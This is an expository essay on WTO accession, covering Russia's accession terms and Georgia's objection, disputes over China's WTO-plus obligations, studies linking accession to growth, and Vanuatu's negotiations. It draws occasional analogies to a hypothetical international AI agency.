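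The customs union still caused a legal problem because Russia was handing control of its tariffs and food safety rules to a joint body, and WTO members needed to know that this body would keep Russia's promises. In May 2011 the three countries signed a treaty that made each one's WTO terms part of the union's law and gave them priority over its other rules, according to USTR's *Report on Russia's Implementation of the WTO Agreement* (2014). Belarus therefore had to follow tariff ceilings that Russia had negotiated, even though it was not a WTO member and gained no rights from them.

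### Georgia's objection

Georgia agreed to Russia's accession in 2004 but withdrew its agreement in 2006, after Russia banned Georgian wine and mineral water. It also objected to the customs posts on Russia's borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, where goods crossed without Georgian control. After the 2008 war, the customs posts became its main complaint. Russia could not settle this dispute by lowering tariffs, because Georgia wanted recognition that these were its borders.

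Switzerland mediated because Russia and Georgia no longer had diplomatic relations. Under the agreement they signed on 9 November 2011, a private company would monitor goods along three trade corridors, two of which ran through Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Switzerland would choose the company, subject to both sides' approval. Russia and Georgia would also exchange trade data electronically. The working party approved Russia's terms the next day, according to PortNews' *WTO Working Party OKs Russia's terms of entry to the organization* (2011).

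Georgia got less than it had asked for. The Polish research institute OSW, in *Russian-Georgian compromise allows Russia's accession to WTO* (2011), considered the deal a success because Georgia had avoided a symbolic loss of sovereignty. But the monitoring would not restore Georgia's control over the two regions, and OSW doubted that the monitoring would be very effective. The monitoring company did not have contracts with both governments until 2018, more than five years after Russia joined. Georgia could no longer respond to delays by threatening to block Russia's entry.

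Western governments pressed Georgia to settle, but accounts differ on how. OSW reports that Georgia hoped for stronger Western support, and that the President of the European Commission promised to continue work on closer economic ties, including a free trade area. *Russia's Accession to the WTO*, by Russia's Gaidar Institute, reports that an EU envoy threatened Georgia in late October, saying the EU might have the rules changed so that a majority could admit Russia. No rule change was needed, because Article XII already allows a two-thirds majority to approve an accession. The threat was therefore credible if members were willing to abandon their practice of consensus to admit Russia.

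Georgia caused only part of the delay in Russia's accession. A 2008 WTO status page lists no formal working party meeting after March 2006, probably partly because of Georgia's objections, but members kept negotiating informally. Russia itself was responsible for the year lost to the joint bid, and the EU settled its last economic disputes with Russia only on 21 October 2011, less than three weeks before the Georgian deal. Georgia's veto therefore had its greatest effect at the very end, when everyone else wanted to finish.

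### What Russia agreed to

The draft working party report was 759 pages long, according to Mondaq (2011). The final version lists 163 commitment paragraphs, compared with the 143 that Qin counted for China. A paragraph can require anything from publishing a regulation to changing how the state runs an industry, so these totals are a poor measure of how strict the terms were.

Russia signed 57 bilateral agreements on goods and 30 on services, according to the WTO Center's *Russian WTO Accession Terms Published*. The average tariff ceiling for all products was 7.8 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent average Russia charged in 2011. For farm products, it was 10.8 per cent, down from 13.2, The Moscow Times (2011) reported.

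Russia's tariff ceilings fell as more members negotiated. The 2004 agreement with the EU set average ceilings of 7.6 per cent for industrial goods and 13 per cent for farm goods. The final averages were 7.3 and 10.8 per cent. The categories may not match exactly, but one would expect a decline when each product gets the lowest ceiling that any member has obtained.

Russia's aircraft tariffs show that it was trying to protect its own manufacturers. It agreed to cut its tariff on wide-body aircraft, which it bought mainly from Boeing and Airbus, from 20 per cent to at most 7.5 per cent. For narrow-body aircraft, which its own factories were trying to sell, the new limit was 12.5 per cent.

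Russia promised that commercial users would pay market prices for gas, according to the Congressional Research Service. Households could still get cheaper gas. The Moscow Times reported that Russia's chief negotiator, Maxim Medvedkov, said the country would also keep its power to set pricing formulas for the "indefinite future". A price that covers the producer's costs and a reasonable profit can still be far below the export price, so the promise reduced the advantage Russian factories got from cheap gas but did not remove it.

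Russia's state trading enterprises had to buy and sell on commercial terms and give foreign firms a fair chance to compete for their business. In a memorandum in the Federal Register (2011), President Obama found that this commitment satisfied an American law on state trading. Outsiders will find the commitment as hard to check as China's promise about state-owned firms.

Russia gave up agricultural export subsidies and agreed to limit its trade-distorting farm subsidies to $9 billion a year at first and $4.4 billion by 2018. It was spending less than $9 billion at the time, so it could initially increase these subsidies. Russian farmers had asked for this option because they expected more competition from imports.

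Russia got several other transition periods. It could keep a pork quota until the end of 2019, and it had five years to phase out some restrictions on foreign life insurers. The most generous transition period was for the car industry. Since 2005 Russia had charged carmakers lower duties on imported parts if they used enough local content, and in 2011 it had raised the required share from 30 to 60 per cent. WTO rules prohibit such conditions, but members let the programme run until 2018.

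| Term | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment paragraphs | 143 | 163 |
| Foreign prices in anti-dumping cases | Allowed, in part until 2016 | No special rule |
| Safeguard against its goods alone | Until 2013 | None |
| Special reviews by the WTO | Until 2011 | None |
| Export duties | Only on listed products | Limits on over 700 tariff lines |
| Local-content conditions | Banned on joining | Car programme until 2018 |

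Russia accepted many WTO-plus obligations but avoided the WTO-minus terms that let other members treat Chinese exports more harshly than anyone else's. The United States and the EU had recognised Russia as a market economy in 2002. They also had less reason to want special protection, because a surge in Russian oil imports would not force their factories to close. Some members of Congress wanted to avoid repeating what they saw as the mistakes of China's accession, but Russia's terms were milder than China's on most points in the table.

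### Advantages for single members

The MFN rule should stop a member from getting a lower tariff for itself alone, but members obtained other concessions from Russia that they did not have to share. The clearest case is Georgia's monitoring agreement, which did not concern Russia's taxes on imports, so no other member could claim the same treatment.

In November 2006, the United States and Russia signed several agreements alongside the one on market access, covering inspections of American meat, licences for products with encryption, patents and copyright, and export duties on scrap metal and copper. According to USTR, Russia had to carry them out whether or not it had joined the WTO. The WTO's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule did not apply to Russia until it joined. After that, a lower export duty on scrap would have to benefit buyers in every member country, so any exclusive advantage of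 this kind could only be temporary.

Quotas can give one exporter a lasting advantage over others. Russia charged a tariff of 15 per cent on the first 530,000 tons of beef it imported each year and 55 per cent on the rest. It reserved parts of some meat quotas for particular members, and competing exporters could not use those shares. The United States obtained an end date for Russia's car programme, which benefited every member that sold parts. The EU later negotiated compensation for European firms in case the programme hurt their exports of parts.

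None of these arrangements fully fits the assumption in Bond, Ching and Lai's model that every concession benefits all members. Russia could offer each government the kind of concession it valued most, and the tariff schedule does not show everything Russia gave up to join.

### Non-application and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

The United States had supported Russia's accession, but it had no WTO relations with Russia on the day Russia joined. Article XIII of the WTO's founding agreement allows either a new member or an existing one to refuse to apply the WTO agreements to the other. The government that refuses must give notice before the WTO approves the terms of accession. The two countries then have no obligations to each other under WTO law, but both keep their obligations to all other members.

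The United States used this clause because the Jackson–Vanik amendment would otherwise have put it in breach of WTO rules from the first day of Russia's membership. Congress had adopted the amendment in 1974, largely to press the Soviet Union to let Jews emigrate. It barred unconditional MFN treatment for certain communist countries unless they allowed free emigration. Russia had long since done so, but the law still made its MFN status conditional, as it had once made China's.

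In December 2011 the United States and Russia each notified the WTO that the agreements would not apply between them. When Russia joined in August 2012, the United States therefore had no right to Russia's concessions, the outcome Clinton had warned Congress about in China's case. The United States also could not bring a WTO dispute against Russia. This gave American exporters a strong argument for changing the law.

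The House of Representatives voted to end Jackson–Vanik for Russia by 365 votes to 43 in November, and the Senate by 92 to 4 in December. The same act imposed sanctions on Russians whom the United States held responsible for abuses in the case of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail. Both governments withdrew their notices on 21 December, as USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Ron Kirk Hails Application of the WTO Agreement* (2012) records. The same day, the United States ended non-application for Moldova, which had joined more than eleven years earlier.

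A member that objects to an applicant can use non-application instead of a veto. Georgia could have done so but would have gained nothing, since it wanted changes at its borders and could get them only by threatening to keep Russia out. The clause also works only because any two countries can trade on separate terms. In an AI agency, a member could perhaps refuse to share chips or technical help with a newcomer, but it could hardly deny one country the benefits of a limit on dangerous models.

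### Membership after 2022

Russia made its first tariff cuts on time, but in August 2014, during the conflict over Ukraine, it banned many foods from the United States and other countries that had imposed sanctions on it. A much larger break followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

Canada withdrew MFN treatment from Russia within days and put a 35 per cent tariff on almost all Russian goods. The United Kingdom, Japan and others also withdrew MFN treatment. In April the US Congress ended normal trade relations with Russia by 420 votes to 3 in the House and 100 to 0 in the Senate. Russian goods then faced US tariffs that mostly date from 1930. In 2023 the United States raised its tariff on Russian aluminium to 200 per cent.

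None of these governments could use non-application, because the deadline for giving notice had passed in 2011. They relied instead on the WTO's security exception, which lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in a war or other international emergency. Russia had won a case under the same exception in 2019, when a WTO panel rejected Ukraine's complaint about restrictions on goods crossing Russian territory.

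The European Union was a more important trading partner for Russia than any of them. It accounted for over half of Russia's trade in 2004, whereas the United States bought only 3.3 per cent of Russian exports in 2010. At first the EU mainly banned particular Russian imports. It then added high tariffs on grain in 2024 and on fertiliser and most remaining farm goods in 2025. The fertiliser tariff rises in steps until 2028.

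American law allows the president to restore normal trade relations with Russia only after certifying, among other things, that Russia has agreed to withdraw its forces on terms Ukraine's government accepts.

Russia remains a WTO member, and China, India and most other members did not withdraw MFN treatment in response to the invasion. It can still bring disputes, and in 2025 it began one against the EU's carbon tax on imports. Before Russia joined, a World Bank study cited by the Congressional Research Service predicted that membership would eventually raise its GDP by 11 per cent. Most of that gain was to come from opening Russia's own service industries to foreign investors, many of whom left after the invasion.

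## How the extra obligations are enforced and what they achieved

After Russia joined, the European Union brought WTO disputes over Russia's tariffs and its restrictions on imported pigs. WTO seminar slides (2019) list both among the disputes involving accession commitments. Most such disputes have been about China. *Mind the Gap* (Qin, 2016) counts more than twenty disputes in about ten years with claims under an accession protocol. Accession commitments now clearly bind a new member, but it is much less clear which of the WTO's general exceptions apply to them.

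### How a promise becomes binding

A commitment paragraph starts as a record of what a diplomat told the working party. In paragraph 210 of the report on Afghanistan, the country's representative agrees that Afghanistan will not use export subsidies, and the working party takes note. Such a record would not normally bind a state, but this one does because paragraph 301 of the report lists paragraph 210 and 36 others as commitments, and Afghanistan's protocol of accession includes everything on that list. The same clause makes the protocol "an integral part" of the WTO Agreement, the organisation's founding treaty. The WTO's dispute rules cover that treaty, so any member can bring a case if Afghanistan subsidises its exports.

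China's protocol works in the same way, except that it also has many obligations in its main text.

A paragraph not on the list has no legal force. In paragraph 9 of China's report, members stated that China's commitments were China's alone and would not affect later accessions. Qin points out that the protocol does not include that paragraph. A later applicant therefore cannot rely on it as law when members ask for the same promises.

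Breaking a commitment paragraph has the same consequences as breaking any other WTO rule. Under the dispute rules, a breach is presumed to have harmed other members unless the member that committed it shows otherwise. Sometimes a complaint is enough to make a member change its policy. In 2004 the United States complained that China was refunding value-added tax to domestic makers of integrated circuits, in breach of its protocol. *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei, 2008) reports that China agreed to stop the refunds.

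Existing members can also use a new member's accession protocol as a defense. If China challenges a restriction on its exports that WTO rules would normally forbid, the importing country can argue that China's protocol allows the restriction.

### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT lets a member break the treaty's ordinary rules for certain purposes, such as protecting public morals or health or conserving natural resources that can run out. The measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protection. But the article provides only that "nothing in this Agreement" prevents such measures, and "this Agreement" means the GATT. An accession protocol is part of the WTO Agreement, to which the GATT is an annex. China's protocol has no general clause on whether the GATT's exceptions cover its terms.

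Suppose a country joins the WTO with a promise not to tax exports, and later taxes exports of tropical timber to save its forests. If the promise counts as an extension of its GATT obligations, the country can argue that the tax conserves a natural resource. Otherwise, the country has broken its promise, whatever the reason for the tax. An older member that never made the promise can tax its timber exports freely.

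Qin described this problem in 2003, before any panel had ruled on it. One question was whether the GATT's exceptions, including the one for national security, would cover China's promises about investment. Qin warned that judges would have to fill such gaps, although the dispute rules forbid them to add to members' obligations or take away their rights.

### Four cases against China

The United States was a complainant in all four of the main cases.

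| Case | Measure | Clause | Ruling | Article XX defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Parts (with Canada and the EU) | Vehicle tariff on car kits | Report, paragraph 93 | Panel found a breach; Appellate Body reversed it | Not settled |
| Publications and Audiovisual Products | Limits on who may import them | Protocol, 5.1; report, 83 and 84 | Breach | Available, but failed |
| Raw Materials (with the EU and Mexico) | Export duties | Protocol, 11.3 | Breach | Not available |
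| Rare Earths (with the EU and Japan) | Export duties | Protocol, 11.3 | Breach | Not available |

**Auto Parts.** China classified car kits, which contain a vehicle's parts ready for assembly, as complete vehicles. Its tariffs averaged 25 per cent on complete vehicles and 10 per cent on parts. At those rates, an importer paid $5,000 on a $20,000 kit instead of $2,000. In paragraph 93 of the report, China had promised to charge no more than 10 per cent if it ever created separate tariff lines for kits. The panel accepted that kits could count as vehicles under ordinary tariff rules but held that China had broken its promise. The Appellate Body reversed the second finding because the panel had misunderstood the Chinese measure. Still, every party to the case, including China, agreed that members could enforce the commitments in the report.

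**Publications and Audiovisual Products.** China had promised to let all firms import and export. But it reserved some imports for state-owned firms, barred foreign-invested firms from importing certain publications and films, and let its broadcasting regulator decide which firms could import films for cinemas. It defended the restrictions as necessary to protect public morals.

The Appellate Body let China use this defence because the promise opens with a reservation that leaves China free to regulate trade in ways consistent with the WTO Agreement. A regulation is consistent with the agreement if it breaks no rule, or if it breaks one but qualifies for an exception. The judges also found a clear link between China's limits on importers and its regulation of the goods they imported. China still lost, because it did not show that the restrictions were necessary.

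The Raw Materials case concerned Chinese duties and quotas on exports of nine materials, including bauxite, zinc and magnesium. China argued that it was conserving resources and protecting health. Section 11.3 of China's protocol bans export taxes except on 84 listed products or where the taxes conform with GATT Article VIII, which deals with customs fees. The section does not mention Article XX, and it lacks opening words like those in section 5.1. The Appellate Body concluded that if the negotiators had wanted the general exceptions in Article XX to apply, they would have written this into the protocol.

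Export quotas break a rule in the GATT itself, so China can invoke Article XX to defend them. Its conservation defence failed because it had not restricted consumption at home in the same way. China cannot invoke Article XX for an export tax, even though the GATT normally allows export taxes.

When section 11.3 came up again, in a dispute over rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, China tried a different argument. It said that each protocol term belongs to the WTO agreement to which it intrinsically relates, so section 11.3, which is about export duties, should belong to the GATT and come under its exceptions. The panel majority found no such relation because the GATT does not require anyone to abolish export duties. One panellist dissented, arguing that section 11.3 expands China's GATT obligations and must be read together with them.

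The Appellate Body took a more flexible approach on appeal. It said that judges must look in each case for an objective link between the protocol term and existing obligations, whether or not the term expressly refers to the GATT. This did not help China with section 11.3. The panel majority's reasoning could also hurt other newcomers, because the further a promise goes beyond the general rules, the weaker its link to them and to their exceptions.

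### A defence that newcomers may lack

Qin (2012), in *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties*, calls the Raw Materials ruling irrational. Even the MFN rule is subject to the general exceptions, so the ruling turned a promise about export taxes into the most "sacred" obligation in the WTO. Qin thinks the judges should have read section 11.3 in light of the whole WTO Agreement, including the GATT, instead of inferring so much from a few missing words.

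Qin also argues that accession terms are written less carefully than the Appellate Body assumed. An applicant negotiates against the entire membership, and China had little WTO experience or legal expertise at the time. Qin finds it hard to imagine that China would have given up the exceptions if anyone had asked, or that members would have opposed them. The second claim seems too strong, because countries that bought Chinese minerals had good reason to want a ban without exceptions, though they would have lost little by allowing them. The panel also found that China's export duties would fail even if Article XX applied.

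Other lawyers have criticised the rulings. *The Integration of Accession Protocols into the WTO Agreement* objects that the Appellate Body has sometimes treated a protocol as a separate agreement, which it is not. Au (2013), in *Reconciling WTO General Exceptions with China's Accession Protocol*, would apply the general exceptions to all accession commitments. Au thinks this would simplify disputes and better balance the obligations of existing members with the expectations of new ones.

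A newcomer that breaks one of its extra promises may be unable to plead the general exceptions, which a founder can plead whenever it breaks a GATT rule. The chapter *The WTO-Plus Obligations* denies that extra obligations create two classes of member, arguing that terms are bound to differ because members negotiate each accession case by case and the system keeps evolving. This fairly explains why China's terms differ from Jordan's, but not why newcomers may lack a defence that founders have.

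Careful drafting can prevent most of these problems. Ukraine's commitments on export duties refer expressly to the general exceptions in GATT Article XX. Russia put its commitments into its goods schedule, which is part of the GATT, so the exceptions apply to them too. A member can also renegotiate its schedule at regular intervals if it compensates the members affected. China, by contrast, could regain the right to tax its exports only by amending its protocol, which Qin considers extremely difficult, if not impossible, or by leaving the WTO.

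In 2003 Qin proposed that members should normally stop asking applicants for WTO-plus obligations. If they make an exception, the protocol should give the reason and explain how the new obligation relates to the general rules. An appendix should list all the special terms in one place, since China's were scattered through a 72-page report. If an applicant volunteers commitments in an area with no WTO rules, such as investment in general, it should be able to decide whether other members can bring disputes over them.

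An AI agency could have the same problem if its treaty let members suspend a limit in an emergency. A late joiner with stricter limits of its own would need to make sure the emergency clause covered those too.

### Disputes without a ruling

The price-comparison clause in China's protocol partly expired in 2016, but there has never been a final ruling on what that means. The protocol gives the date on which one provision lapses but does not state what importing countries must do afterwards. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China’s Protocol of Accession* argues that nothing in the text automatically gives China market-economy status, and that importing countries should keep deciding case by case. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China’s Accession Protocol* uses the working party report to help interpret the expiry.

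China's case against the European Union could have settled the question, but it lapsed in 2020 without a ruling. The parallel case against the United States was still in consultations in February 2019. Chinese exporters therefore still face different methods in different countries, and China has no authoritative ruling to cite against any of them.

Binding rulings on these obligations have become harder to get since the Appellate Body stopped functioning in 2019. A panel report becomes binding only when members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The losing side can therefore block a ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. China and the European Union have joined a substitute appeal system, so they can still get binding decisions against each other. The United States has not joined, so it can no longer be sure of enforcing the promises it pressed China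 to make, and China cannot be sure of enforcing its rights against the United States.

China's obligations have not changed, and it could still comply with a ruling voluntarily. But the incumbents negotiated these terms believing they could enforce them, and they gave China MFN treatment in return. The United States, one of those incumbents, then disabled the appeals system for everyone. An applicant today has to consider that it may still be bound by its promises after the procedure meant to protect it from other members has stopped working.

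### How well new members keep their promises

There is little systematic evidence on how well new members have kept their commitments. Tang and Wei wanted to measure this but could find no suitable data. The WTO's regular trade policy reviews came closest, but they mostly explain a country's policies without checking them against its commitments. Breaches therefore come to light mainly when another member complains, and governments do not complain about every breach.

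China's record in the disputes is mixed. It changed its tax rules for integrated circuits without waiting for a ruling. The ruling on publications and films, which members adopted in January 2010, was harder for China to accept. Qin wrote that China would have to restructure its censorship system to comply and was apparently not prepared to do so.

Even a clear ruling may settle only the measures in the complaint. Members adopted the Raw Materials ruling on 22 February 2012. Three weeks later, the United States, the European Union and Japan filed the Rare Earths case, which raised almost the same issues. By 2019 the United States and the European Union had another raw materials case pending. China did not drop all its export restrictions at once under the threat of losing, so the complainants had to invoke the same clause repeatedly.

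### Trade after accession

Using data for all countries from 1950 to 2006, Allee and Scalera found that countries traded more after a rigorous accession but not after an automatic one. The gains were largest in the first years of membership. They sorted members by whether they joined early, joined automatically or went through a rigorous accession. They also recorded how long each accession took, how many governments could veto it, how many rounds of questions there were, and what the applicant promised. The outcome was a country's total trade in a given year, according to the *Description of Variables in the Dataset* (Allee and Scalera 2012).

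Earlier studies often treated all members alike, which may be one reason their results differed so much. A well-known 2004 study by the economist Andrew Rose found that membership had little or no effect on trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of many studies and put the average gain in trade between members at about 23 per cent, or about 50 per cent with statistical controls. Another recent estimate is 140 per cent. Averages like these include many former colonies that joined without changing any of their policies.

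All this research is hard to interpret because governments choose whether to apply, and those already opening their economies may be the most willing to do so. Researchers can control for income or past trade but not for everything that makes a government want to join.

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed how serious this problem is. They took 94 statistical specifications from 16 published studies and estimated the effect of GATT or WTO membership on outcomes that should have little or nothing to do with it. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" on 34 per cent of them, compared with the about 5 per cent that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold.

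This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of members with non-members. It weakens the comparison between rigorous and automatic accessions less, because only former colonies could use the automatic route, and we can infer little from that about how keen their governments were on reform. But the two groups differed in other ways, so Allee and Scalera's result is strong evidence of a connection but weaker evidence of its cause.

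### Growth and investment

Tang and Wei asked whether accession made countries richer. They studied developing countries that joined the GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001, using data from 1981 to 2003. They compared the change in a new member's growth with the change in other developing countries over the same period. If growth rises from 2 to 5 per cent in the new member and from 2 to 3 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect is two percentage points.

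Their regression for growth has the form

*G*ᵢₜ = *β*₀ log(*Y*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + *β*ₛ + *β*ᵢ + *β*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *G* is the growth of income per person in country *i* and year *t*, and *Y* is income per person the year before. The terms *β*ᵢ and *β*ₜ account for lasting differences between countries and for good or bad years in the world economy. The term of interest is *β*ₛ, the extra growth in a country *s* years away from its accession.

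Economic growth was about 2.4 percentage points higher in the year before accession and stayed high for the next four years. Countries that had to negotiate their entry did much better than those that joined through the former-colony route.

| After joining | Negotiated entry | Former-colony route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Countries that grew faster than before | 18 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Countries that invested more of their output | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
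| Rise in investment as a share of output, third year | 18% | 3% (not significant) |

Because there are few countries, the counts in the first two rows could partly reflect luck. The regressions use more of the data and also show lasting gains only for countries that negotiated. Tang and Wei estimate that accession left those economies permanently about 20 per cent larger than they would otherwise have been, although the faster growth lasted only about five years. For example, growing three percentage points faster for six years makes an economy about 19 per cent larger.

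They tried several ways to deal with the selection problem, including looking at application and accession separately. If the gains came simply from having a reforming government, growth should rise when that government applies. Growth did rise two to four years after application, but then faded and picked up again as accession approached. They also used the economist James Heckman's method, which first models which countries become members and then checks whether unobserved influences on membership also affect growth. They found no clear sign of selection bias.

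Many of the countries that negotiated may also have been recovering from the end of communist rule. Fourteen of the 25 were former communist economies, and they gained more than the others. Tang and Wei point out that these countries joined almost nine years after their change of regime on average, which is late for a simple rebound. But many of them were signing agreements with the European Union in the same period, and the effects of those agreements cannot be fully separated from the effects of WTO accession in the data. The remaining countries also grew faster, but the evidence for them is clear only for the first two years.

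Tang and Wei counted the commitments made by 15 countries that joined under WTO rules and compared the counts with a World Bank index of regulation and the rule of law. More commitments went with faster growth, particularly in badly governed countries. This fits the view of an adviser to the Ethiopian government they quote, that accession assures investors that a government will not reverse its policies. But the groups they compared had only four to six countries each, and the count is rough. For China, Tang and Wei found 147 commitments, Qin found 143 paragraphs, and a later WTO count gave 82.

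### The re-analysis

In *WTO accession and growth*, Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini (2021) extended Tang and Wei's study to 32 newer members and found an even larger effect. Five years after joining, an economy was 30 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the effect on growth continued after that.

A further study by Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to Grow*, covers 150 economies from 1951 to 2019 and looks more closely at the negotiations themselves. Since governments have to carry out most reforms before they join, some of the benefit should come early. Brotto and colleagues measured an applicant's progress by the share of members' questions it had answered so far. Viet Nam had answered 655 of its eventual 3,511 questions before its first working party meeting in 1998, so its score in that year was about 0.19. (Varyanik's slides give Viet Nam only 1,751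 questions in total, so the two sources must count them differently.)

In the main regression, going from no answers to all of them raises yearly growth by 2.7 percentage points. The average score during negotiations was 0.56, which implies about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year (0.56 × 2.7). The estimate is not very precise, as it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Leaving out China does not change it.

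The gain in growth was about 2.1 percentage points for applicants with long negotiations and 0.5 for those with short ones. Brotto and colleagues think the slower applicants grew more because they had to reform more. But countries that negotiated entry to the old GATT also grew about 1.3 points faster between applying and joining, even though members usually asked less of them. Some of the extra growth may therefore come from whatever leads a government to apply.

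Their estimate for the years after joining is harder to believe. They estimate that growth is 3.6 percentage points higher in every year of WTO membership, offset only by a slowdown of about 0.032 points for each extra 1 per cent of income. If investment and openness to trade stay the same, these two effects would eventually cancel out, leaving income at exp(0.036 ÷ 0.032), or about three times, what it would have been without the WTO. That would take many decades, but no trade agreement is likely to triple a country's income. The estimate probably also reflects other good fortune that these countries had after joining.

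Brotto and colleagues argue that applicants cannot choose when to join because members decide. But applicants have some influence over the timing, since those that pass their laws quickly can usually finish sooner, and a government effective enough to do this may also be good for growth. Brotto and colleagues' case against the idea that a single reforming leader explains both accession and growth is stronger, because only 12 of 34 new members had the same chief executive when they applied and when they joined.

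They also estimated each applicant's progress from the progress of its nearest neighbour, or of a country that joined at about the same time. A neighbour's progress should not depend on how well the applicant is governed, so this removes one source of bias. The results were almost the same, and the positive effect disappeared when they matched applicants with countries or years at random. But neighbours often grow quickly at the same time for reasons unrelated to the WTO. Estonia and Latvia, for example, both joined the WTO in 1999 and the European Union five years later.

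The combined evidence suggests that a demanding accession is likely to raise growth, though probably by less than the largest estimates. But both studies measure the effect of a whole package of reforms, so they do not show that every demand is good for the applicant. Lower tariffs on machinery may help a country's factories a great deal, while a ban on export taxes may cost the country money if it supplies much of the world's tungsten and could otherwise raise the price. An incumbent therefore cannot justify the ban by pointing to the growth that followed the whole package.

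## Small and poor applicants and the limits on what may be asked of them

Vanuatu, a group of about 80 islands in the South Pacific, joined the WTO two days after Russia. Its application had taken 17 years. Unlike Russia, it had no veto over a climate treaty to bargain with, and its market was tiny. The United States demanded the most from it, although trade between the two countries came to less than $1 million in 1998.

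### What members wanted from Vanuatu

Vanuatu narrowly missed an easier way into the WTO. In the GATT's last years it was a member in practice, like the neighbouring Solomon Islands, but it did not apply before that status expired. The Solomon Islands entered the WTO with an average tariff ceiling of 80 per cent, while Vanuatu had to negotiate under Article XII. Roman Grynberg, a trade adviser to Pacific governments, and Roy Mickey Joy, Vanuatu's director of trade, describe the talks in a chapter of *WTO Accessions and Development Policies* (2002), published by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. They are hardly neutral, but their account is unusually detailed for negotiations that normally stay secret.

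Vanuatu had no income tax, and taxes on trade made up almost two-thirds of its tax revenue in 1996. It therefore needed room to raise import duties after a cyclone or another disaster. In October 1999 it offered tariff ceilings that averaged 49 per cent and commitments in 18 areas of services, twice as many as the Solomon Islands. Within two days it had nearly finished its talks with the European Union, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Canada and Switzerland.

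The United States wanted Vanuatu to cap its tariffs at around 15 to 25 per cent. It also objected to the country's very high tariffs on alcohol, tobacco and weapons, and wanted access to its telephone market, in which two foreign companies had a monopoly until 2012. Vanuatu asked for two extra years to apply the rules on customs valuation and intellectual property. The United States refused, although least developed countries that were already members had much longer. It also asked Vanuatu, which makes no aircraft and whose airline leases its planes, to join the WTO's optional agreement on civil aircraft.

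Some members of the working party also wanted Vanuatu to revise its land laws, but it had returned all private land to its traditional owners at independence. Grynberg and Joy think a government that tried to change this would last only days in office. Members also objected to price supports for copra (dried coconut), on which Vanuatu had spent $1 million of European aid in 1996. WTO rules did not require the least developed countries to limit export subsidies, but some members said they would not admit any country that had export subsidies on farm goods, and Vanuatu gave up the right to use them.

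According to Grynberg and Joy, negotiators from developed countries privately admitted that they were worried about precedent, the motive that Kennard's model suggests. If Vanuatu got easy terms, larger applicants might ask for the same. The founders of an AI agency might likewise insist on strict terms for a state with hardly any advanced chips, only to avoid setting a precedent that a more capable state could cite later.

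The other members could be gentler with Vanuatu because they knew that the United States would press hard and that they would share in the results. Not all of them were gentle, however. Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor and strong critic of the WTO, cites reports that Australia and New Zealand threatened to cut off technical help for Vanuatu's farmers unless it gave up price supports and special safeguards.

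### The suspension and the second deal

Vanuatu's working party held what should have been its final meeting on 29 October 2001, according to the WTO's *Vanuatu* page. Vanuatu was due to join at the Doha conference the following month. Just before then, its trade minister withdrew the finished agreement for "technical reasons", according to WTO Center's *Vanuatu re-ignites WTO accession process*.

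The main reason was political. Kelsey writes that the treasury and politicians thought the negotiators had given away too much. In the dissertation on Pacific accessions *I Need Some More Kava!*, Waugh adds that an election was near and local businesses were lobbying the trade minister. Vanuatu had been through nine governments during the bid. Its permanent negotiating team had five people and no office in Geneva. The team had barely consulted the politicians who would have to defend the result. It had made larger tariff concessions to protect the land laws and paid too little attention to services.

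Vanuatu asked to restart the process in 2008. Kelsey had doubted that it had any legal right to reopen terms it had already agreed, but members renegotiated them. The Pacific Institute of Public Policy's *Joining the World's Economic Parliament* (2011), a guide to the new package, counts commitments in 10 service sectors instead of 18. The WTO's usual classification has only 12 main sectors, so the two figures may use different units, and the individual changes are better evidence. Vanuatu regained the right to restrict foreign firms in retail, wholesale, education, health, environmental and audiovisual services, and made no promise to admit foreign shops.

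Vanuatu's new tariff ceilings averaged 39.7 per cent, lower than its 1999 offer but well above the American demand. Most were higher than the tariffs it actually charged. It could keep its export taxes on logs and seashells, a right that China had largely given up. But it had only until December 2012 to open an intellectual property office, train at least 15 people and join six international conventions. The General Council approved the package in October 2011, and Vanuatu became a member on 24 August 2012.

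Vanuatu's willingness to walk away probably helped it, because staying out was not much worse for it than joining. The Pacific Institute expected it to "gain little and lose little" from membership. Vanuatu's value as a precedent had probably also fallen by 2011, when Russia had already settled most of its own terms. But the delay cost Vanuatu money. Kelsey reports that it owed the WTO $170,000 in fees by the end of the first round of talks, while its government spent only about $60 million a year in total.

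### The call for restraint

In December 2002, a year after Vanuatu's withdrawal, the General Council adopted guidelines for applicants on the United Nations' list of least developed countries. Under the guidelines, members "shall exercise restraint" in seeking concessions from these applicants and take into account what existing members on the list have promised. USTR's *Accessions of Least Developed Countries* notes that the applicants also get automatic access to the WTO's special treatment for poor countries. Members cannot require them to join the optional agreements on aircraft and government procurement as a condition of entry. That rule is easier to apply than the duty of restraint, because no one can say exactly when a tariff request breaches that duty.

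Nepal and Cambodia joined the WTO in 2004. South Centre's *Operationalising the 2002 LDC Accession Guidelines* (2012), written for developing countries, cites an UNCTAD study that found both had promised significantly more than existing members. These two accessions are a weak test of the guidelines, though, because much of the bargaining probably took place before 2002.

Samoa is a better test because it was also a least developed country in the Pacific, and members approved its terms in the same year as Vanuatu's. Yet its tariff ceilings averaged 21 per cent, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute, and it promised to have no subsidies. The same guidelines therefore allowed Vanuatu's ceilings to be almost twice as high as Samoa's.

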